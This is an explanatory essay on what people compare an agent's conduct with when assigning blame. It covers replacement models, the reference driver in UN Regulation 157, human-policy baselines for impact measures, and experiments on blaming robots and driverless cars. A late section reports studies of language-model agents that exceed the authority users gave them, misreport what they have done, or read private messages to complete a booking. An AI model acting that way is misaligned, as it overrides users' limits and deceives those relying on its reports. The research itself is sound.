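Another way to choose what to compare someone's action with is to imagine a different person in their place. Earlier work usually compared a cause with its absence, according to *The role of counterfactual reasoning in responsibility judgments*, but in social situations people can instead imagine how somebody else would have acted. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) turned this idea into the counterfactual replacement model.

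They tested it with a story about villages that build ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, and any of them may be too busy to help. Suppose that a carpenter helps and the village builds its ship. To work out how responsible he is, the model imagines that he had said no and that the village had asked the other carpenters one by one. If the first of them would have said yes with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on, the chance that somebody would have replaced him is

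replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − pₙ)

The product is the chance that all n others would have said no. If three other carpenters would each have said yes 40% of the time, replaceability is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. The model predicts that people hold the carpenter less responsible when replaceability is higher.

In the first experiment, 50 people rated how responsible craftspeople were for a ship, from 0 to 100. Another 50 rated how responsible gears were for a working machine, where other gears of the same colour could have replaced a broken one. The number of possible replacements ranged from none to three. For craftspeople, the fitted model gives a rating of about 88 with no replacement, 77 with one, 70 with two and 66 with three. Each extra replacement lowers the rating by less than the one before, because somebody would probably have stepped in already.

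To test the simpler explanation that people just give less credit to members of larger groups, the second experiment also varied how busy each possible replacement was, or how brittle in the case of gears. Participants gave a craftsperson with four replacements an average rating of 69.5 when all four were busy and 63.3 when all four were fairly free, even though the group was the same size in both cases.

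The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, added information about how busy the person who helped had been. This allowed a test against a rival called counterfactual potency, which multiplies two probabilities:

potency = (chance that the helper would have been unavailable) × (chance that nobody would have replaced her)

On this view, a busy person who helps should get more credit, since it is easy to imagine her saying no. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that the same reasoning would make a hesitant killer more responsible than a determined one. Participants tended to give more credit to the less busy helper, though for people the effect was too small to be reliable. It was much stronger for gears, perhaps because participants thought a sturdy gear was a better gear.

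The table shows how well the replacement model fitted the average ratings, and how many people, out of 50 in each group, each model described best. The equal-contribution model gives everyone the same rating, because everyone did an equal share of the work. The other rival in the second experiment was a version of the replacement model that ignored how available the replacements were, and in the third it was the counterfactual potency model.

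| Experiment | Rated | Correlation with average ratings | Replacement model best | Equal contribution best | Other rival best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Craftspeople | 0.99 | 32 | 18 | Not tested |
| 1 | Gears | 0.96 | 37 | 13 | Not tested |
| 2 | Craftspeople | 0.91 | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| 2 | Gears | 0.92 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | Craftspeople | 0.92 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Gears | 0.98 | 37 | 11 | 2 |

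The correlations are high, but a sizeable minority in every group seems to have ignored replacements altogether. In the third experiment, the model that did best also had an extra term for how available the helper had been, which could raise or lower the rating to fit the data, while the potency model lacked this flexibility. The comparison accounted for the models' complexity, but the result is better evidence against potency than for any particular account of why availability mattered.

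The paper originally stated that participants were randomly assigned to rate either people or gears. Wu and Gerstenberg (2025) corrected this in a corrigendum, explaining that in each experiment the first 50 participants rated people and the next 50 rated gears. The error does not affect the result about the number of replacements, because every participant saw many different numbers of them. But it weakens the comparison between people and gears, since participants who signed up early may have differed from those who signed up later.

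### From replacements to competence

Every ship in these experiments was built and nobody did anything wrong, so the ratings measured credit. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the model to work for harm too. In their example, Alice asks one of her three neighbours to water her plants while she is away, but he forgets and the plants die. Wu and Gerstenberg think he seems less responsible if the other neighbours would also have forgotten. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe a related finding by Fincham and Jaspars (1983) that people assign less responsibility when they believe others would have done the same.

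The competent-person standard gives a different result, because a competent neighbour would have watered the plants however forgetful the real neighbours are. In the shipbuilding model, the replacement is whoever is available, and any of them would have done the job equally well. The model therefore cannot show whether people would compare a careless carpenter with a careful one or with the other careless carpenters in the village.

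People may also compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had not been there. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, showed participants a small grid world, much like those used to test impact measures. A red figure tried to reach a star while a blue one pushed boxes into or out of its way. One group judged whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, another judged what Blue intended, and a third judged how responsible Blue was. The first group's answers had a correlation of 0.82 with the third group's, which rose to 0.94 when the first two groups' answers were combined.

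In one scene, Blue pushed a box into Red's path although another box already blocked the star. Participants thought Red would probably have failed even without Blue, but still held Blue very responsible because Blue seemed to want Red to fail. Asking what would have happened without Blue is therefore a good comparison for some judgments, at least when combined with intention. The study did not compare this with asking what would have happened with a competent helper in Blue's place.

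Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that the comparison people make depends on the question. People judging an action may imagine the same person acting differently, while people judging the whole person may compare her with other people. This seems plausible, but their experiments did not vary the question.

### A reference driver in numbers

Rules for automated driving have to define what a competent person would do in terms an engineer can test. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if her driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving falls far below that standard.

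UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020, applies a similar standard to systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver does the following:

- She takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, once the other car has moved further sideways than cars normally drift within a lane.
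- She takes another 0.75 seconds before she starts to brake.
- Her braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 5.6 metres every second. The reference driver loses 6.4 metres of it before she brakes, 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and 0.7 metres after that. She therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when she starts to assess the risk. If the gap is longer, the model counts a collision as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it.

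If the reference driver took one second longer to react, she would need about 15.5 metres, and many more collisions would count as excusable under the model. The regulation's driver is always paying attention but still has human reactions, whereas an average over all real drivers would include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added a second driver model, which can brake gently before a situation becomes critical. The second driver will sometimes avoid a crash that the first could not. Both models are meant to represent a competent and careful driver, so that description alone does not determine a single baseline.

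The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which the government must write with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be. The first aim uses a competent person as the baseline, while the second uses a world in which nobody deployed the vehicles.

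Whether automated cars make roads safer depends on what they replace as well as how well they drive. If they mostly replaced bad drivers, roads could become safer even if the cars drove worse than a careful person. Roads could also become more dangerous even with cars that drove very well, if those cars mostly replaced train journeys.

The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the principles in June 2025. At that time, it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

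### A human policy as the baseline

An impact measure could use the same idea. The baseline would be the state the world would have reached if a competent person had been in the agent's place:

s′ₜ = sₜ(π_H)

Here π_H is a human policy, a rule for what that person would do in each situation. It has the same form as the default policies in the previous section, but the designer chooses it because it is competent, not because it is usual.

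Suppose that a competent household helper goes to fetch the parcel. In version A of the kitchen case, where the owner has forgotten the tap, the helper closes it. In version B she finds the owner filling the sink and leaves it alone. In version C she would not have knocked the tap on, or would have closed it at once if she had. With the usual reward, weight and deviation measure, the robot's totals are:

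| Version | Kitchen with a competent helper | Robot only fetches the parcel | Robot also closes the tap early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sink not full, floor dry | 10 − 2·2 = 6 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |
| B | Sink full, floor dry | 10 − 2·0 = 10 | 10 − 2·1 = 8 |
| C | Sink not full, floor dry | 10 − 2·2 = 6 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |

The robot does the right thing in all three versions, and in version A it loses points for letting the kitchen flood. But the table has the right answers only because somebody worked out in advance what a competent helper would do.

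The designer also has to decide what the helper knows. If she sees only a running tap, she will do the same thing in versions A and B. A court would usually expect a reasonable person to find out what she easily could, for example by calling out to the owner. The designer would have to include that kind of checking in π_H too.

The designer also has to decide how well the helper acts. Suppose that in version A she is slow and reaches the tap after the sink has filled but before the water spills over. The baseline is now a full sink and a dry floor. A robot that lets the kitchen flood differs from this baseline in one feature, and so does a robot that closes the tap early. Both get 10 − 2·1 = 8, so a small change in the helper's speed has removed the robot's reason to save the floor.

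This happens because the measure penalises improvements too. Negligence law doesn't, so a driver isn't liable for being more careful than a reasonable person. A designer could copy the law and penalise only outcomes that are worse than the helper's. The robot would then lose points for the flood but not for closing the tap early. But the designer would again have to specify which outcomes are worse.

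Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting how far an agent can depart from human behaviour. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that a person might take. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighted by how likely a person would be to choose each one. The agent is then at most 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action. If q is 0.1 and one in 1,000 of the plans people choose would flood the kitchen, at most one in 100 of the agent's would.

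The limit holds for any kind of harm, even one the designer never thought of. But it is only as good as the human behaviour it starts from, so if most people drive past running taps, the agent probably will too. The limit also weakens if the agent makes many choices in a row this way, because the risk can grow at each step.

### Which human?

A competent courier, housekeeper and plumber would each do something different about the kitchen tap. Specifying the agent's role narrows the choice of comparison, since roles carry duties, but even competent housekeepers differ in strength and in how long they have worked in the house.

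Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied how people make this choice when they imagine a reasonable person. They wrote 11 stories in which someone causes harm, and listed 15 facts about each defendant, including characteristics, habits and actions. In one story, Nadia shoots her violent husband while he is attacking her. The facts about her include her age, her red hair, her love of oil painting and her failure to seek help after an earlier hospital visit.

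On average, participants said a reasonable person would share 59% of the facts with the defendant. They marked only 6% as different, and 95% of those were actions. They were more likely to keep a fact if it was normal, and more likely to change one if it was abnormal and under the defendant's control. In Nadia's case, the most common change was that she should have sought help.

Participants disagreed much more when asked which characteristics should officially define the standard. A generic reasonable person averaged 68 out of 100. Standards that mentioned a personal characteristic, such as being a woman, averaged 55, and those that mentioned a disposition averaged 52, with many ratings near the ends of the scale. Two jurors could therefore apply the same instruction with different people in mind. Wu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people often judge reasonableness by what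 they would have done themselves.

If people treat a robot in the same way, they will probably imagine it with the same wheels and single arm, which are normal and which it can't change, and alter only its decision to drive past the tap. They would then be comparing it with a competent robot rather than a competent human. None of the 11 stories was about a machine, so this is only a guess.

### When the agent can do more than a person

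A human baseline can also set too low a standard. In the two-car example, the reference driver needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid a crash. A system with the same brakes that started braking after 0.1 seconds would need about 4 metres. At a gap of 7 metres, the system could therefore avoid a crash that a competent person could not. But the crash is part of the human baseline, so the system is not penalised for letting it happen.

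An injured passenger is unlikely to accept this as an excuse. Courts already hold people with more skill to a higher standard, and judge a surgeon against a competent surgeon rather than a competent passer-by. One could likewise compare each automated system with a competent system of its type.

But then the standard depends on what manufacturers have managed to build. If every system on the market reacts slowly, a slow system will look competent, which brings back the problem of harmful customs. If one manufacturer makes a much better system, all the others may suddenly look negligent. A human standard has the advantage of staying roughly constant. It works better as a minimum than as a target, and meeting it does not guarantee the second aim of the British Act, that roads should be safer overall.

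A robot can also do worse than a person at something very easy. It may brake faster than any person and still fail to understand that a woman with her sleeves rolled up wants the sink full. A competent person would rarely make that mistake, so the human baseline is appropriately demanding here.

### When no person does the job

Some agents do work that no person has ever done. A person can check one bank payment carefully, but no person checks a million in an hour. If the agent blocks a thousand honest customers, there is no record of a competent person doing the same job to compare it with. Tobia's mixture of the average and the ideal is then missing the average, because there is no usual way of doing the job.

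The designer could break the work into pieces and ask what a competent clerk would have done with each payment. This will catch many ordinary mistakes, but it will miss harm that comes from the scale of the work, which a clerk never had to consider because she could not have caused it. For example, a rule that looks sensible for any one payment might cut off every shop in a small town on the same afternoon.

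A team of people could instead review the agent's plan before it starts. Their judgment would then be the baseline, but only for the problems they foresaw.

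## How people judge robots, driverless cars and AI agents

People blame machines without first working out what a competent person would have done in the machine's place. Psychologists study these judgments mainly by giving two groups the same story, with a person acting in one version and a machine in the other.

This method helps test inaction baselines because they don't depend on who acted. If a car stays in its lane and hits a pedestrian, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the driver had done nothing is the same for a human driver and a computer. If people blame the computer more, something besides that difference must be affecting their judgment. They may expect more of the computer, see its intentions differently, or distrust driverless cars in general.

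### Robots that leave the switch alone

Malle and four colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015). In their story, a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people more strongly expected the robot than the man to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone.

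A 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, showed some participants a picture of the robot. The difference between judgments of robots and humans appeared when the robot looked mechanical but not when it looked humanoid. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz later found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

The inaction baseline assigns a deviation of 0 to anyone who leaves the switch alone. These participants judged the robot more harshly than a deviation of 0 would imply, apparently because they expected it to save the larger number. They may have been comparing its choice with what a good robot would have done. But somebody dies in this story whatever the robot does, so it is a poor guide to how people judge ordinary carelessness.

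### A standby driver that never touches the wheel

A driving experiment gives a cleaner test because it includes a machine that does nothing throughout. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with two drivers. One drives, while the other watches and is supposed to step in if the first makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine.

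In the stories about missed interventions, the car is heading for a pedestrian, neither driver swerves, and the pedestrian dies. American participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. A further version had a single machine driver. The machines received these averages:

| Who was in charge of the car | Study 1 | Study 2 |
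|---|---|---|
| One machine, driving alone | Not tested | 75.6 |
| One machine driving, another watching | 68.0 | Not tested |
| A machine driving, a person watching | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| A person driving, a machine watching | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The watching machine in the last row never took control of the car. The person would still have driven into the pedestrian if the machine had done nothing since the start of the journey, or nothing only in the last second, so its deviation is 0 under both inaction baselines. Participants rated it at about 50, while machines that had made no mistake in the other stories in these studies were rated at only about 20.

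The case in which the machine drives alone is weaker evidence, despite the machine's higher rating. If the machine had done nothing since the morning, the car would have been parked and the pedestrian would be alive, so the inaction baseline also attributes the death to the machine. Only the stepwise baseline gives 0, because the car would keep rolling towards the pedestrian if the machine did nothing in the last second.

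The watching machine also had a job that required it to act, like Hart and Honoré's gardener, and a competent driver in its place would have swerved. The result therefore fits both normality and the competent-person standard. We can't infer from it how people would judge a machine with no such job, such as a parcel robot that drives past a tap.

Participants were harsher on a watching driver who intervened wrongly. In those stories, the car was on a safe course until the watching driver steered it into a pedestrian. The fitted model's estimate for a machine that did this is about 83 in the first study and 79 in the second. But nobody else was at fault, so the whole difference from 50 can't be attributed to omission bias.

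### How people divide the blame

Awad and colleagues mainly studied how people divide blame between a person and a machine. When neither driver swerved, participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine in both studies, whichever of them was driving. Participants also rated a machine lower when it was paired with a person than when it was paired with another machine.

Comparing outcomes can't explain that last result. In both cars, the pedestrian would have lived if either driver had swerved, so each driver made the same difference. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they suggest that people may prefer to trace harm to a voluntary choice and may be unsure whether machines make such choices.

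The gap between person and machine may also be much smaller than 17 points. It was 10.7 among 375 people who read the story as a realistic newspaper report, and only 2.6 when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The researchers rightly stress that the direction was the same each time, but a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale would hardly change anyone's mind about who was at fault.

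Other studies of partly automated cars have had conflicting results. In a study described in a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. In another, described by Young (2022) in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, participants put most of the blame on the driver for crashes that the researchers thought a driver could not reasonably avoid. If the researchers are right, participants held the driver to a stricter standard than the competent person of negligence law, because they were comparing the driver with somebody more alert than most people can be while a machine does the driving.

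Some people hold the owner of a driverless car responsible when it crashes. McManus and Rutchick found that varying the features of the technology changed how responsible participants held the buyer for a deadly crash. They conclude that it matters how far the buyer was in charge (agency) and whether the harm came from something she did (commission). Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, instead trace users' responsibility to foresight. Participants expected users to foresee what a driverless car might do, even though users had no control over it. If so, people may be comparing the owner with one who saw the danger and never sent the car out.

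### Crossing a solid white line

Drivers often have to choose between breaking a rule and holding up traffic. In 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to follow a police officer's directions around a parade, and traffic stopped. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) mention this incident in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, which reports three experiments on such choices.

Each British participant read nine stories, including one about an ambulance stuck in traffic and one about a pedestrian who steps into the road. A professional driver or a fully autonomous system was in charge of the vehicle, and the instructions gave both an impeccable safety record. Participants rated blame from 0 to 10. The averages below combine the two kinds of driver:

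| What the vehicle did | Participants | Blame after the worse outcome | Blame after the better outcome | Whom participants blamed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line, which is legal | 129 | 3.92 | 2.15 | The autonomous system, but only in emergencies |
| Crossed a double solid line, which is illegal | 152 | 5.49 | 2.90 | The autonomous system |
| Stayed behind a double solid line | 171 | 3.54 | 1.52 | The autonomous system |

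The third experiment tested inaction, with a vehicle that stayed in its lane. The researchers had expected people to be lenient with an autonomous system in this case, since people think of machines as followers of rules, but they report that it received more blame than a human driver. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the averages they give for the two kinds of driver are too high to fit their averages for the two outcomes. In the second experiment, where the vehicle broke the rule by crossing the solid line, the autonomous system also received more blame, with an average of 4.54 compared with 3.86 for the human driver.

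Staying in lane attracted less blame overall than crossing the line, but the outcomes were also milder, which may explain some of the difference. Every bad outcome in the second experiment was a collision with minor injuries, while some in the third were only traffic jams. Staying in lane is also not quite the same as doing nothing, because the vehicle braked in the emergencies, whereas a car that took the no-op would have continued at full speed.

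The outcome affected blame more than anything else the researchers varied, and they conclude that people judge by results more than by the driver's choice. But every story ended by telling participants what would have happened if the vehicle had made the other choice, and this alternative was better after a bad outcome and worse after a good one. Participants may therefore have been responding to this comparison as well as to the outcome itself.

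In the first two experiments, the stated alternative was not crossing the line, and in the third it was crossing it. People seem able to use either, but experiments that supply the alternative cannot show which one people would have thought of themselves.

### What people think machines are good at

The first of these experiments fits an idea that members of the same group had tested earlier. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues proposed that people judge each kind of driver by what that kind does well, expecting computers to react fast and precisely and humans to read a situation and anticipate trouble.

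In their first experiment, 206 people read six stories about road incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, an accident without injury, and an accident with injuries. For half the participants the driver was an autonomous system, and for the other half it was an experienced human. In five of the six stories, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human. The difference was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation, and it disappeared for near misses.

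The exception was a story about a stopped bus, where participants blamed the human more. The researchers suggest that an alert driver should have been ready for somebody to step out, because passengers who get off a bus often cross the road. In the other stories the danger came without warning, and only fast reactions would have helped. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

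A second experiment tested the explanation on 200 new participants. The researchers wrote two versions of each of four stories, one with a clear warning sign and one without:

| Story | Clear warning | Little warning |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | He was facing the road | He was facing away and steps backwards |
| One of two people talking steps into the road | They were quarrelling | They were chatting pleasantly |
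| People step out from in front of a parked vehicle | It was a bus | It was a lorry |
| A child runs into the road | Another child was waving from the far side | Another child was reading on the far side |

Participants blamed the autonomous system more when there was little warning, and the human more when the warning was clear. This is some of the better evidence for a competent-agent standard from experiments with machines, because the comparison changes with the abilities people attribute to each driver. It is also evidence against the view that people compare the machine with an ordinary human in its place, since that comparison would give them no reason to blame the machine less when a person could have seen the danger coming.

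The evidence isn't strong, though. The crucial result accounts for only about 2% of the variation and would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time if there were no real effect. The researchers measured blame and trust but inferred what participants thought each driver could do in each story. They also cite work by Franklin and colleagues in which harder situations reduced blame equally for humans and machines, although a situation can be harder without being more sudden.

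The line-crossing experiments give this account mixed support at best. When the manoeuvre was legal, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human in emergencies, as the account predicts. Without an emergency, they blamed the two about equally, although the account predicts more blame for the human. When the manoeuvre was illegal, they blamed the autonomous system more whether or not there was an emergency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge an illegal manoeuvre by whether it should have happened at all, rather than by how well the driver carried it out. This explains why the autonomous system got more blame for crossing the line illegally, but not why it also got more blame for a legal manoeuvre in an emergency.

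If the capability account is broadly right, people will judge machines by a different standard as they learn what machines can do. Today, an owner might put little blame on a robot that drives past a running tap, because she assumes it can't tell a forgotten tap from a sink somebody is filling. She would blame it more after seeing it tell the two apart.

### Imagining a person at the wheel

*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a paper that the education campaign PAVE publicises, finds that people hold a driverless car's manufacturer liable even when the car is not at fault, for example when another driver hits it from behind. Participants judged the manufacturer more liable than either the driver or the manufacturer of an ordinary car in the same position.

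The reported reasoning is close to putting a person in the machine's place. People notice that the occupant was not in control, imagine, without prompting, that she had more control, and conclude that she would have done more to avoid the accident. They then infer that the technology stopped her from protecting herself.

Unlike most of the experiments with machines, this one bears on what people imagine when nobody gives them an alternative. They hold the imagined occupant to a higher standard than the law's reasonable person, because that occupant avoids a crash that somebody else caused. A real driver would often have been hit anyway. The comparison is also lopsided, because people had less reason to imagine a better driver when the ordinary car already had a person driving it.

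This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people expect machines to react faster than humans. One group of participants seems to have thought that the machine should have done better than a person in a sudden emergency, while another thought that a person would have done better than the machine in accidents that were not the car's fault. Perhaps people think of different abilities when they judge different accidents. Or people who distrust driverless cars may compare the car with whichever alternative makes it look worse, much as Alicke would predict. In the *Public Perception* study, people who did not trust autonomous vehicles were more likely to respond in this way. But distrust alone would not lead people to blame the human more in the story about the bus.

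Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, examine how American product liability law would apply to various crashes and conclude that manufacturers are right to worry about the legal risk. They argue that juries might hold a manufacturer liable even when its car did not cause the crash.

Product liability law also involves a comparison that has no counterpart when people judge each other. In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design was available. This means comparing the machine with a different machine, such as a car with a brake pedal for the passenger, rather than with the same machine making a different choice. People who imagine the occupant having more control may be making a similar comparison without thinking of it as a question about design.

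### Trial judges and the price of an injury

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether professional judges keep distrust of a technology separate from the standard of care. They asked 967 sitting American trial judges to each assess an accident involving either an autonomous vehicle or a human-driven one. Some judges assessed fault and others compensation.

The accidents were identical, but the judges assigned more responsibility to the autonomous vehicle. They may have held it to a higher standard, as the capability account would suggest for at least some accidents. But a higher standard doesn't as easily explain why they also awarded more compensation when an autonomous vehicle had caused the injury, since the injury and the defendant were the same.

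Compensation is supposed to cover the victim's losses, and a broken leg costs no more to treat when a computer was driving. The amount shouldn't depend on the baseline used to judge the driver's conduct. Dislike of large companies can't explain the difference either, since the same defendant would pay in both versions. The judges appear to have reacted to the machine itself, and that reaction may also explain some of the extra fault they assigned.

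In any experiment that compares humans with machines, a gap in blame may arise because people make a different comparison when they judge the machine, or because they are suspicious of machines whatever the comparison. Reversals such as the one in the bus story are more informative than another result in which people blame the machine more, because suspicion alone would push every rating in the same direction.

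### What users will put up with

Most side effects that designers worry about are much less serious than a fatal crash. *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, 2021) reports two surveys about these milder effects, one on a robot vacuum cleaner and one on an autonomous car, each with 183 respondents. Respondents were willing to tolerate side effects that did not threaten safety, but they wanted the system to minimize them. Many were willing to help by giving the system feedback or rearranging their surroundings. Respondents trusted the system less if its side effects did not diminish over time.

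These surveys measured tolerance, so we can't tell from them which comparison people were making. Suppose an owner doesn't mind her vacuum cleaner scuffing the skirting board. She may think the scuff is a small change from how the wall looked before, that all vacuum cleaners do it, or that a careful person would have scuffed it too. She would give the same answer on the questionnaire in each case.

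The result about trust is a little more suggestive. People who expect side effects to diminish are apparently comparing the robot's current behaviour with its past behaviour, or with that of a robot that had learned from its mistakes. None of the standard baselines includes the agent's earlier record, so a robot that scuffs the same wall every day gets the same penalty each time, even if its owner becomes more annoyed with each repetition.

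People's willingness to help also matters for designers. An owner who would move a vase out of the robot's way only needs to know in advance that the robot might break it, even if the robot assigns the vase the wrong value.

### What the user authorised

Users who hand a job to an AI agent can compare what it did with what they asked for. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied complaints about agents built on language models. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to identify 4,367 that described at least one failure of delegation.

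The researchers define such a failure as behaviour that departs from how the user expects an agent to carry out the task. Their 23 categories include agents that exceed the authority they were given, misreport what they have done, or use up time and money without making progress. They describe a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often felt regret when an agent overstepped the limits they had intended to set, even though they rated the finished work as successful.

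These findings suggest a further candidate for the comparison behind blame. People may compare an agent's conduct with what they authorised it to do.

Turning this into a baseline takes some care, because an instruction usually allows many ways of doing the job. One option is to measure the distance to the nearest permitted outcome. Let Π be the set of policies that the user authorised. The penalty is then

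β·min d(sₜ; sₜ(π))

where the minimum runs over every policy π in Π. If any authorised way of doing the job would have led to the actual state, the penalty is 0.

In the kitchen case, the result depends on how broadly the owner's permission reaches. Under a narrow permission, the robot may fetch the parcel and must leave taps alone unless it opened them itself. Under a broad one, it may also close taps that somebody has forgotten. With the usual reward, weight and deviation measure, the totals are:

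| Version | Narrow: only fetches the parcel | Narrow: also closes the tap | Broad: only fetches the parcel | Broad: also closes the tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the owner forgot the tap | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| B: the owner is filling the sink | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C: the robot knocked the tap on | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The narrow permission gives the same totals as the inaction baseline. The broad one removes the penalty for saving the floor in version A, but it gives the robot no reason to save it, because the robot may close the tap but doesn't have to. Authorisation can therefore explain why an owner complains when her robot meddles, but not why she complains when it drives past a tap she never mentioned.

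The formula also misses the case that Pochampally and colleagues studied. Suppose an agent books the flight its user wanted but reads her private messages to find her travel dates. An authorised policy could have made the same booking by asking her for the dates. If the deviation measure covers only the booking, the distance is 0, even though she has good reason to be angry. She cares how the agent got the dates, so authorisation seems to work better for comparing actions than for comparing states of the world.

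There is still little evidence that people use this comparison. The regret that Pochampally and colleagues found is probably the most direct support, because the users were unhappy even though they were content with the result. But regret is different from blame, and in the case of John and Ellen, people expected more regret from the person they judged less harshly. A user who regrets handing over a task may also be blaming herself for trusting the agent.

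The Reddit posts cannot show whether users complain more about overstepping or about incompetence, because the researchers chose posts in which an agent had departed from its user's expectations and left out complaints that an agent was simply not capable of the job. Some of the failures that remain have little to do with permission. In a follow-up with 73 experienced users, one of the failures they had met most often was an agent that kept running without making progress. The user had authorised the agent to work on the task, and her complaint is that a competent assistant would have noticed that it was stuck.

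In Carro and Lagnado's hacking experiment, participants blamed the AI even though it was doing what its user had authorised, but they blamed it much less than they blamed him. His instructions may have reduced the blame to some extent, but they plainly didn't excuse the AI, perhaps because the owners of the accounts had authorised nothing. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car has authorised nothing either, and authorisation can only be the standard for people who were in a position to give it.

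Overstepping and incompetence are also hard to tell apart, since a competent assistant normally stays within her instructions. An experiment could separate them by using cases where acting competently conflicts with staying within instructions. One agent might freeze a payment to an obvious fraudster when it had no authority to touch payments. Another might delete every file in a folder, as its user had told it to, including one that a careful assistant would have asked about. If people blame the first agent more, they are mainly comparing its conduct with its instructions, whereas if they blame the second more, they care more about competence than permission.

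### From a rating to a complaint

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written stories about fictional events. The technology in them is often fictional too. In the line-crossing experiments, for example, the autonomous system could drive itself anywhere, and participants had to guess what such a system would be like.

The instruction that both drivers had an impeccable safety record may also have affected the results. Participants in the collision groups of the first two experiments then read about nine crashes in a row. The nine autonomous cars may have looked more like one driver that had crashed nine times, whereas nine human drivers could each have been unlucky once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people group autonomous vehicles together in this way, but they use the idea to explain trust and don't raise it as a problem for their comparison of blame.

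Small differences in wording can matter too. Liu and Du found that people blamed the automation in a partly automated car more than its human driver. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the stories in that study described the machine's failure as a malfunction and the human's as inattentiveness. Readers might well judge those two failures differently even if a machine were responsible for both.

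When a participant gives a machine a blame rating of 50 out of 100, it is often unclear whom she means to blame. Awad and colleagues found similar ratings for the car and the company that made it, and they wonder whether some people blame the car only as they might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. If participants really mean the company, the relevant alternative is something its engineers could have done months earlier, and a baseline that replaces the car's last action is the wrong comparison.

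Awad and colleagues also discuss how far such ratings carry over to real crashes. They note that hypothetical stories seem to predict how people judge others better than how they behave themselves, which is mildly reassuring for research on blame. But people who hear about a real crash also see pictures of the victim, read opinion pieces, and learn what their friends think. If the crash becomes the subject of a political argument, people may judge it in ways that no short story would have predicted.

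Blame is less closely related to trust when the driver is a machine. In the first line-crossing experiment, the correlation between blame and trust was −0.77 for human drivers and −0.58 for autonomous systems, so blame accounted for about 59% of the variation in trust in the humans and 34% in the machines. Trust in a particular autonomous car depended heavily on what people had thought of the technology before they read the stories, so someone might blame a car very little and still refuse to ride in one.

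Jury verdicts involve more than individual judgments of blame, because jurors hear evidence, receive instructions on the law and have to agree with each other. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* is a registered experiment in which participants act as judges in six imaginary traffic cases. In March 2026, the researchers added a group that reads the cases without the legal framing, to test whether that framing changes how much fault people find and how much money they award.

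For a household robot or a software agent, the more likely consequence is a complaint from its owner, who must first notice the problem. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. People who read a vignette learn exactly what the machine did, but the owner of a flooded kitchen may find only a wet floor and a parcel, and not know that the robot drove past the tap.
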